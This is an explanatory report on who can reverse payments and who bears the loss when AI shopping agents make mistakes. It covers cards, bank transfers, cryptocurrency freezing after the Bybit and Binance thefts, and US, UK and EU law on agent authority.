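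For those eight weeks, a SEPA direct debit is easier to reverse than a card payment because the user doesn't have to show grounds for a refund, submit evidence or wait for a ruling. The user could reverse the payment for the second desk, for a desk that was too wide, and for most other things an agent might buy by mistake. But the merchant can still demand payment for goods it delivered, and may take the user to court. Businesses that use SEPA's separate scheme for payments between companies have no right to a refund of debits they authorised.

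If the agent instead pushes a euro transfer, the user loses the eight-week refund right and must rely on a recall, which may fail. Two payments of the same amount, from the same account to the same shop, can therefore differ greatly in how easily they can be reversed. An agent that picks the faster payment method may give up its user's strongest protection without either of them noticing.

### Schemes that compensate fraud victims

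Some countries have added protections for otherwise final transfers, mostly to help fraud victims. A UK rule that took effect in October 2024 requires firms to reimburse customers who are tricked into sending money, up to £85,000. Victims have 13 months to claim, and firms normally have five business days to pay. The rule also covers very small businesses and charities.

Firms can deduct up to £100 from each claim, which would be a fifth of a £500 loss. They can refuse claims from customers who were grossly negligent or took part in the fraud, although the negligence exception and the deduction don't apply to vulnerable customers. The scheme excludes card payments, international transfers and disputes with legitimate sellers. It would help the user if the desk shop was fake, but not if a real shop accepted two orders.

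The Payment Systems Regulator, which introduced the rule, found that firms reimbursed 86% of the money lost in covered cases during the rule's first three months. The sending and receiving firms paid the victims whether or not anyone later recovered the funds, and most of the money did not come back from the fraudsters.

Brazil's Pix, an instant payment system run by the country's central bank, has a special return mechanism that gives a fraud victim 80 days to report a payment. The recipient's bank freezes whatever money it can find in the account and returns it if the banks conclude that the payment was fraudulent. The mechanism also covers banks' technical failures, but not cases where the payer enters the wrong details or has a disagreement with a seller.

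Fraudsters tend to empty their accounts quickly. According to the central bank's figures, the original mechanism recovered less than a tenth of the amount that victims claimed. A newer version, mandatory since February 2026, lets banks trace money through further accounts. The British and Brazilian percentages count different sets of claims, but the size of the gap still suggests that making payment firms compensate victims can work even when the money is gone, whereas returning only what banks can find depends on someone noticing the fraud within minutes or hours.

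### What reversible payments cost merchants

Visa processed 106 million card disputes in 2025, 35% more than in 2019. Chargeflow reports that Visa handled 281.3 billion transactions in the year to September 2026. The periods differ, but the figures suggest roughly one dispute for every 2,700 payments.

A merchant that loses a dispute can lose both the payment and the goods. Handling a dispute also costs the bank money, whether or not the complaint is justified. Mastercard's *What's the true cost of a chargeback in 2025*, based on work with the research firm Datos Insights, estimates that each disputed transaction costs a US financial institution $9.08 to $10.32 to process. That is about 2% of the desk's price, but many times the value of a typical x402 payment.

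Merchants with many disputes also face penalties. Visa's monitoring programme flags merchants whose ratio of fraud reports and disputes to online sales exceeds 1.5%, according to Digital Transactions' *A Year into VAMP, Visa Issues New Dispute Resolution Tools* (2026). Acquirers have lower thresholds of 0.5% and 0.7%, which gives them their own reason to drop merchants with high ratios. In most regions, according to Chargeflow, Visa flags a merchant only if it also has at least 1,500 fraud reports and disputes in a month, and can then charge a fee of $8 for each one.

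A fairly small number of disputed agent orders could push a merchant over the limit. A shop with 100,000 online orders a month might already have 1,000 fraud reports and disputes. If agents placed 20,000 of those orders and one in 40 led to an additional dispute, the total would rise to 1,500. Chargeflow's *User Consent in Agentic Payments* confirms that Visa does not give agents' orders a separate allowance. Shops could respond by blocking agents or refunding doubtful purchases before they become disputes.

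Some cardholders dispute purchases they did make, which the industry calls friendly fraud or first-party misuse. Some do this deliberately to keep the goods and get their money back, while others don't recognise the charge. The merchant loses the same amount either way. In *Chargebacks in agentic commerce*, an article for the payment processor Checkout.com, Scavetta (2025) expects confusion over forgotten purchases to become a major cause of these disputes as agents do more of the shopping. That seems plausible, since someone who never visited a shop is less likely to recognise its name on a statement.

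Merchants can challenge false fraud claims through a Visa procedure called Compelling Evidence 3.0. The merchant has to find two undisputed purchases that the same cardholder made 120 to 365 days before the disputed one. At least two identifying details have to match across all three purchases, including either the IP address or the device. If the evidence qualifies, liability moves back to the issuer.

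Agents make these details less useful. Visa's 2024 rules required the internet address to be the cardholder's own and the device identifier to be one the cardholder could verify. An agent in a data centre would probably supply neither. An agent inside the user's own browser might supply both, but then the merchant could have trouble telling whether the user or the agent placed the order.

### Preparing for disputes over agents' orders

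Merchants can't always choose whether to accept orders from AI agents. McSaveney (2026) reports in *Shopify lets AI agents place orders, NZ stores switched on* that the online shop platform Shopify changed its checkout on 28 September 2026 so that agents in a shopper's browser can change the delivery address, apply a discount code and, once the shopper agrees, place the order. Agents could already search a store and fill a cart. Merchants didn't have to turn the new feature on, and Shopify's documentation doesn't describe a way to turn it off.

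Two months later, Shopify began giving merchants more evidence to use against chargebacks on agents' orders, as PYMNTS's *Shopify Gives Merchants Proof to Fight Agentic Order Chargebacks* (2026) reports. In March 2026, it had already started letting merchants who use its payment service read available documents from the cardholder's bank on why it opened a chargeback or decided it in the customer's favour, according to Shopify's *Issuer memos now available for disputes* (2026). A merchant could use these memos to learn whether banks find its records of agents' orders convincing.

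For now, disputes over agents' orders go through the existing categories. Chargeflow lists fraud, cancelled subscriptions and goods that don't match their description as the main Visa grounds for a dispute. A general record that the user once set up a shopping agent is not enough to prove consent, so Chargeflow advises merchants to prove it for each disputed order with evidence of the user's delegation to the agent, the cart the user approved and the agent's identity.

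Scavetta recommends that merchants keep order details, timestamps, session records and agent identifiers where available, and record the user's instructions and limits. The instructions and limits may be difficult to obtain, because the user gives them to the agent, often in a private conversation, and the merchant sees only what the agent or its protocol passes on. Without the instructions, a merchant can show what the agent ordered but may struggle to show that the user wanted it.

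According to Chargeflow, earlier purchases at more than one merchant can count as evidence under Visa's Compelling Evidence 3.0 from 24 October 2026. An agent that compares prices across the whole web will often send its user to unfamiliar shops, where the user won't have made the two earlier purchases required. The change helps those shops answer fraud claims, but not complaints about the goods themselves.

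Some of the suggested preparations would help users as much as merchants. Scavetta advises shops to put cancellation links in confirmation emails, use names customers will recognise on bank statements, and state clearly when an AI system started the purchase. A user who received two confirmation emails for the same desk could cancel one order before it shipped. That would cost the shop far less than a chargeback and spare the user a dispute that the shop could win by showing two genuine orders and a clear no-returns policy.

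## Cryptocurrency payments: finality, freezing and recovery

If the agent had paid for both desks in cryptocurrency, the user would have no card issuer to complain to, and no card network rules would require the shop to return the second $500. Cryptocurrency payments are recorded on a blockchain, a ledger of which many computers keep identical copies. Before adding a payment, those computers check that the payer's private key signed it and that the payer hasn't already spent the money. They can't check whether the payer wanted two desks, and they have no procedure for reversing the payment.

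### How a payment becomes final

A payer can usually cancel a cryptocurrency payment before the network adds it to a block, which is a batch of ledger entries. To do this, the payer sends a competing version that carries a higher fee and directs the money back to their own wallet. Bitcoin adds a block about every ten minutes and Ethereum every 12 seconds, so someone who has to notice a mistake first can rarely cancel in time.

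Bitcoin miners are computers that compete to add blocks of transactions to the ledger by doing calculations that take a lot of computing power. The network accepts the version of the ledger with the most computation behind it. To overturn a payment, an attacker has to redo the calculations for its block and every later one, then overtake the honest miners, who keep adding blocks. A Bitcoin payment therefore becomes harder to overturn over time but never absolutely final.

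Nakamoto calculated the probability that an attacker who is z blocks behind the honest miners eventually catches up. If the attacker controls a share q of the computing power and the honest miners control p = 1 − q, the probability is (q/p)^z, provided q is smaller than p. For an attacker with 10% of the power who is six blocks behind, that is (1/9)^6, or about 1 in 530,000.

The recipient's actual risk is higher, because the attacker can start on a secret version of the ledger as soon as it pays and may find some blocks while the recipient waits for six. Nakamoto treated the number of secret blocks as a Poisson variable with mean zq/p, here two-thirds of a block, then multiplied each possible number's probability by the attacker's chance of catching up from there. These products add up to 0.0002428, or about 0.02%.

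*Double Spend Races* (Grunspan and Pérez-Marco, 2017) showed that this figure is too low. Nakamoto assumed that the six honest blocks took exactly the average time, a little over an hour. Sometimes they take longer, which gives the attacker more time to work in secret, and allowing for this raises the risk to about 0.06%. The correction matters more against stronger attackers. If the attacker has 30% of the power, the recipient needs to wait for 32 blocks to push the risk below 0.1%, rather than the 24 given by Nakamoto's method. Waiting for 32 blocks takes more than five hours.

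Both figures describe a risk to the shop, not a realistic way for the user to recover the money. As Nakamoto pointed out, attackers can only try to take back money they recently spent. To reverse the payment for the second desk, the user would have to become the attacker, and would need a tenth of Bitcoin's computing power for even a 0.06% chance of recovering $500.

Ethereum replaced its miners in 2022 with validators, who lock up ether, the network's currency, as a deposit and vote on blocks. A block becomes final after validators with two-thirds of the deposits have backed it in two rounds of voting, which usually takes about 13 minutes. To overturn a final block, validators with at least a third of the deposits would have to cast conflicting votes, and the protocol penalises such votes by destroying deposits.

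Sellers to agents often don't wait for a payment to become final. *SoK* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of blockchain payments between agents, describes systems such as x402 in which the seller provides the service once the payment appears in a block. For a two-cent data query, the seller can reasonably accept the small risk of a later reversal. The user gains nothing if the seller waits, because it is already too late to cancel the payment.

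### Who can still stop the money

Money sent in a final payment isn't always lost. The entry stays in the ledger, but someone may be able to freeze the money at its new address or send it back in a new transaction. Whether they can depends on which currency the agent used and where the recipient moves the money.

Stablecoins are the easiest cryptocurrencies to freeze. USDC balances, for example, are held in a program on a blockchain, and the issuer, Circle, can use that program to stop an address from moving its USDC. Tether can do the same with USDT. *Binance hack recovery* (The Korea Daily, 2026) explains that some issuers can also transfer frozen tokens to another address without the holder's consent. The issuer decides whether to act, though a court or the police may press it to, and it can respond to a large, public theft in under an hour. Bitcoin and ether have no issuer to freeze them,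 so a thief has good reason to swap stolen stablecoins for them immediately.

Freezing also makes stablecoin payments less final for honest sellers. A company that sells data to an agent could accept stolen USDC in good faith and later find it frozen.

Exchanges, the companies that trade cryptocurrency for customers, control the keys to money that customers deposit, so an exchange that recognises stolen funds can refuse to release them. After a theft of about $570,000 from users of the trading service Curve Finance in August 2022, the exchange Binance froze or recovered most of the money within days, according to Blockworks' *Binance Recovers Majority Funds Stolen in Curve Finance Hack*. Freezing helps only when the thief deposits the money at a cooperative exchange. Marino and Juels note that thieves can choose exchanges that barely check identities, or use mixers, services that combine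 many people's coins to hide where each came from.

Courts can order people and companies to return money that was stolen or sent by mistake. But a judge can't move bitcoin without the private key. An order works only if it reaches a holder who will obey it, or an issuer or exchange that controls the funds. The process usually takes weeks, and legal fees can easily exceed $500.

The most drastic remedy is to change the ledger's balances by agreement. In June 2016, an attacker exploited a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund run by a program on Ethereum, and took about 3.6 million ether, then worth more than $50 million. The fund's rules stopped the attacker from withdrawing the ether for several weeks. During that time, Ethereum's developers wrote software to move the ether to a contract from which investors could reclaim it. Most of the network adopted the software on 20 July, 33 days after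 the theft began. Opponents kept running the old software, and their version of the ledger survives as a separate currency, Ethereum Classic.

The DAO's investors were rescued in unusual circumstances: there were many of them, they held a large share of all ether, and the stolen ether stayed in one place. Some people called for a similar rescue after the Bybit theft in 2025, but Ethereum's developers rejected the idea. Stolen ether now moves into other applications within minutes, so reversing a theft would also reverse payments by uninvolved people.

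Operators intervene more quickly on networks that a small group can control. In October 2022, the operators of Binance's BNB Smart Chain halted the network after a theft, stopping every user's payments. Fortune's *binance smart chain halts after exploit* (2022) gives initial estimates of $100 million to $110 million stolen and $7 million frozen, so the halt secured about 7% of the loss. Operators would not halt a network over one user's duplicate order.

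### Proposals for reversible tokens

In 2022, Kaili Wang, Qinchen Wang and Dan Boneh of Stanford University proposed ERC-20R, a reversible version of ERC-20, the standard format for tokens on Ethereum. Payments would become final after a short dispute period, during which the sender could submit evidence of theft to a decentralised panel of judges and ask them to freeze the tokens. If the thief had already passed the tokens on, the program would trace them and freeze matching amounts in the accounts that received them. The judges would then consider the case in full and either return the tokens or release them.

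This would bring back much of what Nakamoto wanted to avoid, because someone has to pay the judges and recipients can't fully rely on their money until the period ends. An exchange that accepted stolen tokens too early could have them frozen after the thief had swapped them for ether. The proposal was mainly a response to theft. A panel could decide to return the $500 for the second desk, but the shop would have the same defence as in a card dispute.

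The Stanford team built a prototype and presented the design to start a discussion. In September 2025, Circle's president, Heath Tarbert, told the Financial Times that the company was considering whether it could make fraudulent transactions reversible and still keep settlement final. The two aims are compatible if the reversal is a second payment in the other direction, as with a chargeback. Circle has also published code for an escrow contract that can refund a buyer before the seller collects the money. But when thieves took USDC from Binance a year later, Circle relied on freezing, and Binance had no dispute period in which to recall the tokens.

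### Recovery after the Bybit and Binance thefts

On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in Ethereum tokens from the exchange Bybit, according to TRM Labs' *The Bybit Hack*. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025), a public notice issued five days later, reported that the thieves had already converted some of the tokens into bitcoin and other currencies spread across thousands of addresses on several blockchains.

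Little of the money stolen from Bybit came back. In April 2025, Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, reported that 3.84% of it was frozen and that investigators had lost track of about 28%. The Daily Hodl (2025), a cryptocurrency news site, relays a report that the thieves had turned all of it into ordinary money by September, through Chinese and Russian brokers. That can't be exactly right if some was still frozen, but the victims seem to have secured only a few percent.

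The Binance theft was about four times as large. On 29 October 2026, thieves emptied the exchange's internet-connected wallets on ten blockchains, mostly within about 20 minutes. Estimates of the loss range from $6.34 billion (Binance) to $6.43 billion (the blockchain analysis firm Elliptic). The FBI attributed the theft to TraderTraitor, its name for the North Korean operation behind the Bybit theft.

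This time issuers froze about $1.8 billion, or 28% of the loss. Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026), which draws on TRM Labs, reports that Tether froze 971.1 million USDT 37 minutes after the main theft and Circle froze 823 million USDC three minutes later. The thieves still held about $2.4 billion in ether and bitcoin, which no issuer can freeze.

By 23 November, US authorities had helped to freeze, seize or return more than $2.9 billion, according to the Justice Department's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026). Tether and Circle had therefore secured roughly three-fifths of that total in the first 40 minutes. Governments and companies secured the rest over nearly four more weeks.

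The type of asset stolen probably explains much of the difference from Bybit, where the thieves took tokens tied to ether. A smaller theft four days after the one at Binance is consistent with this. Thieves took about $49 million from the Brazilian exchange Mercado Bitcoin in roughly 25 minutes, and stablecoin issuers froze about $10 million of it, according to the same roundup, Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Chainflip loses $12 million to apparent key compromise*. Investigators may also have become faster since 2025.

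Freezing the money was much quicker than returning it. By 12 November, US prosecutors had court approval to seize or restrain more than $1.2 billion, but *Binance Hack Money* (Stone, 2026) explains that restraining an asset only locks it where it is. On 23 November, the Justice Department began forfeiture proceedings for more than $1.1 billion, which *US moves to recover over $1B in crypto* (Casiano, 2026) identifies as USDC. Binance also obtained a worldwide freezing order from a court in Abu Dhabi on 18 November, covering up to $6.5 billion and about 26,000 addresses. Binance can serve notice of the order through the blockchain.

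That order didn't stop the thieves from moving money they controlled. Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026) reports that Elliptic found they moved about 488,000 ether, worth $860 million, between 17 and 20 November. At least 2,310 bitcoin had gone through coinjoins, which combine several people's transactions to make them harder to trace. Elliptic saw few signs that the thieves had turned the money into cash, so investigators may still intercept more.

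The first confirmed return came on 2 December, almost five weeks after the theft. BitGo, which issues the stablecoin USD1, used its control over the token to move about $28 million, less than half a percent of the loss, from a wallet linked to the thieves to Binance. The Korea Daily describes this as the first recovery of stolen assets, although *How hard is it to recover the $6.3 billion hackers stole* (CBS News, 2026) reports an earlier statement by Binance that recovery had begun within a day. A council that can intervene on the Arbitrum network also took cryptocurrency from one of the thieves' addresses. One investigator valued it at about $32 million, but Arbitrum's token holders have to vote before anyone can move it.

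Binance's customers did much better than these figures suggest, because the exchange had replaced everything by 13 November, using its own money and two insurance funds. It could afford to, and it had a business to protect. *Binance Repays Users After $6.3B Hack, but SAFU Is Half Full* (Brooks, 2026) reports that the exchange's main emergency fund now holds about $500 million, about 8% of the cost of another theft this size. An agent that pays from its own wallet has no exchange to reimburse its losses.

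### The second desk on three rails

The recovery rates from these thefts are a poor guide to what happens after a $500 mistake at a desk shop, because a real shop isn't laundering money through thousands of addresses and the user knows whom to ask. But the tools that stopped $1.8 billion in 40 minutes are almost useless against the shop. Circle could freeze the shop's USDC but has no reason to, since the shop shipped two desks in response to two signed payments. The user can ask for a refund or, if the shop refuses, sue.

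If the shop is fake, the user can report the theft to the police and the issuer. But a fraudster can swap $500 of USDC for ether within a minute, and investigators are unlikely to pursue it as urgently as they did for Binance. By contrast, a cardholder's right to dispute a payment doesn't depend on anyone deciding that the loss is important. If the agent sent the money to the wrong address, there may be no one who can return it, because nobody holds the key to some valid addresses.

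Cryptocurrency offers the least recourse of the three rails for this kind of payment, although a wire or instant transfer to the same shop might be no easier to reverse.

| | Cards | Bank transfers | Cryptocurrency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can reverse a payment | The issuer starts a chargeback, and the network rules on it if the banks disagree | The sender for some ACH errors, the payer's bank for direct debits, and otherwise usually the recipient or its bank | The recipient, by refund. Some stablecoin issuers can move frozen tokens, and courts can order a return |
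| On what grounds | Fraud, missing approval, processing errors, or problems with goods and refunds | Mostly unauthorised payments and errors in the payment itself. SEPA consumer direct debits need no grounds for eight weeks | Any reason for a refund. Issuers and exchanges act mainly on theft, fraud or legal orders |
| Until when | Usually 120 days from payment or expected delivery | Five banking days for ACH reversals, eight weeks for authorised SEPA consumer debits. Instant transfers are final within seconds | No fixed deadline, but freezing works only until the money moves beyond an issuer's or exchange's control |
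| At whose cost | The merchant, or its bank if the merchant can't pay | Usually the recipient. In the UK, payment firms reimburse many fraud victims | The recipient, or an exchange that chooses to compensate its customers. Otherwise the payer bears the loss |
| The mistaken $500 payment | Reversible if the shop has only one order on record, or owes a refund for a returned desk | Reversible by SEPA consumer direct debit, possibly by ACH as a duplicate, and rarely by wire or instant transfer without the shop's consent | Reversible only if the shop agrees or a court orders it to pay |

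## Who bears the loss when an authorised agent buys the wrong thing

A shop might recognise a duplicate desk order as a mistake, but other mistakes look like normal sales to everyone except the user. Wagman imagines asking an agent to plan a family holiday for up to $5,000. The agent books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. It also accepts a counteroffer in which the airline's own agent has removed the checked bags without saying so. The user authorised the spending, and every merchant supplied what the agent ordered.

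Suppose the flights cost $2,000 on a US credit card. The best remedy is a US Department of Transportation rule for airlines, not a payment protection. For flights at least a week away, airlines must offer customers who book directly either a free 24-hour hold on the fare or free cancellation within 24 hours. A user who reads the confirmation email the same evening may therefore lose nothing, but one who reads it after the 24 hours have passed probably loses the $2,000.

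A chargeback over the service itself would probably fail, because the airline is ready to fly the family on the dates on the tickets. The user could instead tell the issuer that nobody authorised these particular flights. Whether that works depends on how the law defines authority.

### Authority to use a card or account

The CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, defines unauthorised use of a credit card in *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions*, part of Regulation Z. Use is unauthorised if someone other than the cardholder uses the card without actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder gets no benefit from it.

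An agent has actual authority to do what the user told it to do, and implied authority to fill in the details. Davis Wright Tremaine contrasts an order for two Bon Jovi tickets at up to $400 each with a standing request for the usual groceries, which leaves the agent some discretion. Apparent authority depends on what the user's conduct leads others to believe. A user who asked for flights on 12 June gave no actual authority to buy them for 19 June. But the user gave the agent a working card, and the airline couldn't see the instruction, so a court could easily find apparent authority.

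The official comments on Regulation Z also hold a cardholder liable when a relative or coworker borrows the card and spends more than agreed, unless the cardholder had already told the issuer to stop accepting that person's purchases. The comments leave the question of authority to state law, and Davis Wright Tremaine notes that courts haven't yet applied agency principles to autonomous AI systems.

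A user can also create apparent authority by paying charges without objecting. In a case published by FindLaw, an employee ran up charges on a company's American Express card without actual or implied authority. The federal appeals court in Washington held that the company had given her apparent authority by repeatedly paying the statements without protest. By the same reasoning, a user who repeatedly pays for an agent's odd purchases may find it harder to dispute the next one.

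Debit card users have less protection. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, which interprets Regulation E, a consumer who gives someone access to an account is "fully liable" if that person exceeds their authority. The liability lasts until the consumer tells the bank that the person no longer has permission. Cancelling the agent's access after the flights appear on the statement would prevent further payments but would not recover the money already spent.

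Even if this exception can't apply to software, the user still bears the loss unless someone obtained the access by fraud. Lexaris, a legal database, reproduces an earlier version of Regulation E that defines a person as a human being or an organisation, so an agent may not be a person. But under the text in BankersOnline's *Part 1005*, a transfer counts as unauthorised only if "a person other than the consumer" initiates it. If an agent isn't a person, the consumer presumably made the payment using a tool. If the relevant person is the company that runs the agent, the consumer gave that company access.

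Goodwin therefore considers the question between users and banks largely settled, with the user responsible for what an agent does with their credentials. Lande (2026), writing for the law firm Dickinson Bradshaw in *New Reg E Liability*, is less sure. He warns that banks could end up covering the losses from agents' mistakes, and asks whether an agent that buys 260 chicken nuggets with a debit card has in effect stolen the card. He also suggests that a consumer could claim that a false promise about what the agent would do led them to hand over the card. That argument might work against a fraudulent product, but it seems implausible for an ordinary agent that misreads a date, and Goodwin's view fits the text better.

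Regulation Z also lets credit card users dispute charges for goods or services they didn't accept. An older version of the rule, reproduced by LegalFix, refers to acceptance by the consumer "or the consumer's designee". An airline could argue that the agent was the designee and accepted the tickets when it booked them. Goodwin expects some users to claim non-acceptance when they simply regret the purchase.

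### Contracts made by software

Even if the issuer refunds the user, the airline might still have an enforceable contract. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law, covers "electronic agents", which are programs that act without a person reviewing each step. Two such programs can form a binding contract even if nobody knew about the deal. Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* concludes that AI agents arguably qualify as electronic agents. Every state except New York has adopted the Act, and the federal E-SIGN Act also recognises contracts made by electronic agents, as long as the law attributes the agent's action to the person it would bind.

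According to UETA's official comments, the intention to make a contract comes from the "programming and use of the machine". That phrase fits a company that writes its own stock-ordering software. But Proskauer points out that one party programs a shopping agent and another uses it, and their interests can differ. If a developer built its agent to favour a partner airline, the user would have a better argument that the booking reflected the developer's intention.

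The Act also lets individuals undo a mistake they make while dealing with another party's electronic agent, if that agent gave them no chance to prevent or correct it. A contract can't take this right away. The individual must report the mistake promptly, return or destroy what they received as the seller directs, and have gained no benefit from it. Someone who orders a market report by mistake and reads it has already benefited, so this right is of little use for most data purchases.

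Lawyers disagree about whether the right covers mistakes by the buyer's own agent. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* interprets it as letting people avoid an agent's transactions if they had no chance to correct an error. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) also describes a right to reverse such transactions, and advises companies that supply agents to let customers review each purchase before it becomes final.

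The official comments support a narrower reading, under which the right covers only human errors, such as typing 1,000 instead of 100 on a shop's order page. Errors by an electronic agent are left mainly to the general law of mistake. On that reading, the family would have no special right to cancel, because it typed the right date and its own agent chose the wrong one. Even on the broader reading, the airline could reply that its checkout displayed a summary before payment. Under the comments, a confirmation screen is a sufficient opportunity to correct an error, though the drafters had a human reader in mind.

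Under the general law of mistake, a buyer whose mistake the seller did not share can usually cancel only if the seller caused the mistake or had reason to know of it, or if enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. In one of Proskauer's hypotheticals, a user asks for two boxes of "101 Dalmatians" dog food and gets 101 two-packs of food for Dalmatians. A seller might be expected to question that order, but a family's flight booked for 19 June instead of 12 June would not look unusual.

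UETA helps more when the buyer and seller have agreed on a procedure for catching errors. If only one side follows it, that side can avoid an order containing an error that the procedure would have caught. An agreement requiring the airline to compare each booking with the user's signed dates might qualify. However, the provision covers errors in transmission between the parties, and a court could decide that the agent's misunderstanding happened before transmission began.

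### The UK and the EU

British and EU payment law puts more weight on consent. Under the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017 and the EU directive they were based on, a payment is authorised if the customer consented in the form agreed with the payment provider. The provider must normally refund an unauthorised payment. The customer bears at most £35 in the UK or €50 in the EU, unless they acted fraudulently, deliberately broke their security obligations or were grossly negligent. A record that someone used the card isn't necessarily enough to prove that the customer consented.

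These rules could help a user whose agent obtained a card number without permission, but they are less useful to the family. If the user and the bank had agreed that the agent's credential could signal consent, the flights were probably authorised, even though the user wanted a different weekend. If the user had instead shared a banking password against the bank's terms, the bank might argue gross negligence.

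Both regimes also allow refunds of some authorised card payments and direct debits within eight weeks. The customer must have authorised the payment without knowing its exact amount, and the amount must exceed what they could reasonably have expected. A customer whose agent accepts an open-ended hotel bill might qualify, but one whose agent buys correctly priced flights for the wrong date would not.

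Section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act 1974 makes a British credit card user's card company jointly liable with the seller for misrepresentation or breach of contract when the item costs more than £100 and no more than £30,000. The airline doesn't breach its contract by flying on the agreed date. The missing bags might support a claim if the airline's agent described the fare misleadingly, but a court would have to decide whether a false statement that only software received can mislead the user. The 14-day right to cancel online purchases doesn't apply to the flights either, because it excludes passenger transport.

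In the EU, a user can't recover the cost of a mistaken purchase by suing the AI company for a defective product. The new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It compensates people for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for a purely financial loss such as a useless ticket. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

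Courts elsewhere have resisted treating software as legally responsible for its mistakes. Gilbert + Tobin's *Agentic commerce* describes a Canadian case in which Air Canada's chatbot gave customers wrong information about discounted fares. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal treated it as part of the airline's website.

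The Singapore case of Quoine v B2C2 is closer to an agent's bad purchase. A fault on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange led automated programs to trade ether at about 250 times its market price, and Quoine reversed the trades the next day. In 2020, Singapore's Court of Appeal held that the reversal broke the contract. To decide whether there was knowledge of the mistake, the court considered what the programmer knew, because the trading program always responded to the same inputs in the same way. That reasoning is harder to apply to a language model, whose developer can't predict which flights it will choose.

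### Where to put the loss

Under ordinary agency law, someone bound by an agent's unauthorised deal can seek compensation from the agent, but software has no money to pay it. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) reports an analysis by the law firm Gamma Law, which points out that US courts can't impose damages on an AI system and must find a responsible user, developer, platform or other legal entity.

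The user's natural alternative is to claim against the AI provider, but the provider's terms may block the claim. Proskauer found that early agent devices generally came with terms that disclaimed responsibility for what the device did and required users to cover claims arising from it. A court might refuse to enforce very one-sided terms, and would then have to work out what the provider had promised. Goodwin sees this dispute between user and provider as the main unsettled risk. Its example is an agent that books a connecting flight within every stated limit but leaves only an hour to clear customs and recheck the bags. The user never specified that there had to be enough time to make the connection, because a human travel agent would not need to be told.

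In November 2026, a panel at The Clearing House's annual conference discussed who should pay when agents exceed their instructions. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that a New York enforcement attorney wanted AI providers to bear these losses. The proposal is attractive because the provider receives the instruction, chooses the purchase and can correct the same fault for every user. It would also make providers accept liability that their current terms often avoid. But it would not cover purchases that fall within the agent's instructions, which may include the hotel 40 minutes from the beach.

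US law now roughly leaves the loss with users, which gives them a reason to write careful instructions and set limits. But when an agent books the wrong weekend, the user's request may have been perfectly clear, and writing it more carefully would not have made the model more reliable.

Merchants have a strong objection to bearing losses over instructions they never saw. That objection is weaker when they contributed to the mistake, as the airline may have done with the bags. Total Retail's *Agent Provocateur* says it is unclear whether a retailer that discloses its cancellation terms to an agent has met its duty to inform the consumer. Large merchants can use their contracts to pass disputed losses to the agent platform. Goodwin expects smaller ones to have less bargaining power, so a rule that makes merchants bear the loss first could leave a family-run hotel paying for a large technology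 company's error.

Banks and card issuers are well placed to refund users quickly, but they can't easily prevent the mistake because they may see the payment without the instruction behind it. Payments Dive reports that Mike Lozanoff, JPMorgan Chase's head of merchant services, said it wasn't clear who would be responsible for fixing a purchase that an agent had hallucinated.

In December 2026, regulators were examining whether banks' liability policies for AI agents are unfair, according to PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026). New York's acting financial superintendent, Kaitlin Asrow, had raised the issue in June, and her department is considering how its existing consumer protections should apply, according to Ashurst Perkins Coie's *New York’s Financial Regulator Turns its Attention to Agentic Commerce*. The National Consumer Law Center (2026) has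 asked a congressional committee to make sure consumers stay protected.

### American Express's promise to cover agents' errors

Without waiting for a rule, American Express announced protection for erroneous purchases by registered AI agents on 14 April 2026 (Fortune, 2026). Its *The next generation of commerce* describes this as a future benefit, with fuller terms to come. When it made the announcement, the company had published some of the technical specifications but was still developing the one for registering agents.

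The protection would apply to US credit cards that American Express issues itself. The agent must be registered and send the company a record of the purchase the cardholder approved. If the agent then buys something that doesn't match the record, American Express would cover the full price and other reasonable charges resulting directly from the error. Cardholders must first try to return the purchase where possible, and they keep their normal dispute rights.

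The wrong weekend is a nearly ideal claim if the approved record included the dates. The hotel is more doubtful, because American Express may reject claims that depend on subjective or unverifiable wishes, and gives "best" and "really nice" as examples. It might reject "near the beach" for the same reason, but should not reject "within ten minutes' walk of the beach". The airline's counteroffer would count as an error only if the record called for checked bags.

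This promise is significant because it covers payments that were authorised but wrong, which card disputes usually don't. American Express could easily withdraw it, since the company reserves the right to change the terms at any time. The published terms don't specify whether the company would absorb the cost or recover it from the agent's developer or the merchant. The user would get the same refund whoever paid, but only the developer could respond to the loss by improving the agent.

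### Making the cheapest preventer pay

Wagman suggests assigning each loss in advance to whoever could have prevented it at the lowest cost. Her precedent is the card industry's shift to chips. Before October 2015, US issuers usually bore the loss when a criminal used a counterfeit card in a shop. The card networks then moved certain counterfeit losses to whichever side hadn't adopted chip technology. A shop without a chip reader had to pay if it swiped a counterfeit copy of a chip card, so it had a good reason to buy a reader.

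We can apply the same logic to the flights with made-up but plausible numbers. Suppose an agent chooses the wrong date in one of every 1,000 bookings, and each mistake wastes $2,000. The expected loss is $2 per booking. If the provider can automatically compare the dates for one cent and catch 90% of the mistakes, the expected loss falls to 20 cents. Asking the user to confirm the dates takes perhaps 20 seconds of their time, worth about 13 cents at $24 an hour. If the user catches 90% of the remaining mistakes, that saves another 18 cents, so asking is only just worthwhile.

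For a $200 ticket, asking the user to check would save less than two cents on average but cost 13 cents. On these assumptions, the provider should always compare the dates, and should also ask the user when the possible loss exceeds about $1,500. Making the provider pay for wrong dates would encourage it to follow this rule, though it might ask too often because it doesn't bear the cost of the user's time.

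The cheapest preventer changes with the mistake, even within one holiday.

| What went wrong | Who could probably prevent it most cheaply | What would have to be on record |
|---|---|---|
| Flights on the wrong weekend | The AI provider, by comparing the booking with the requested dates | The dates the user gave |
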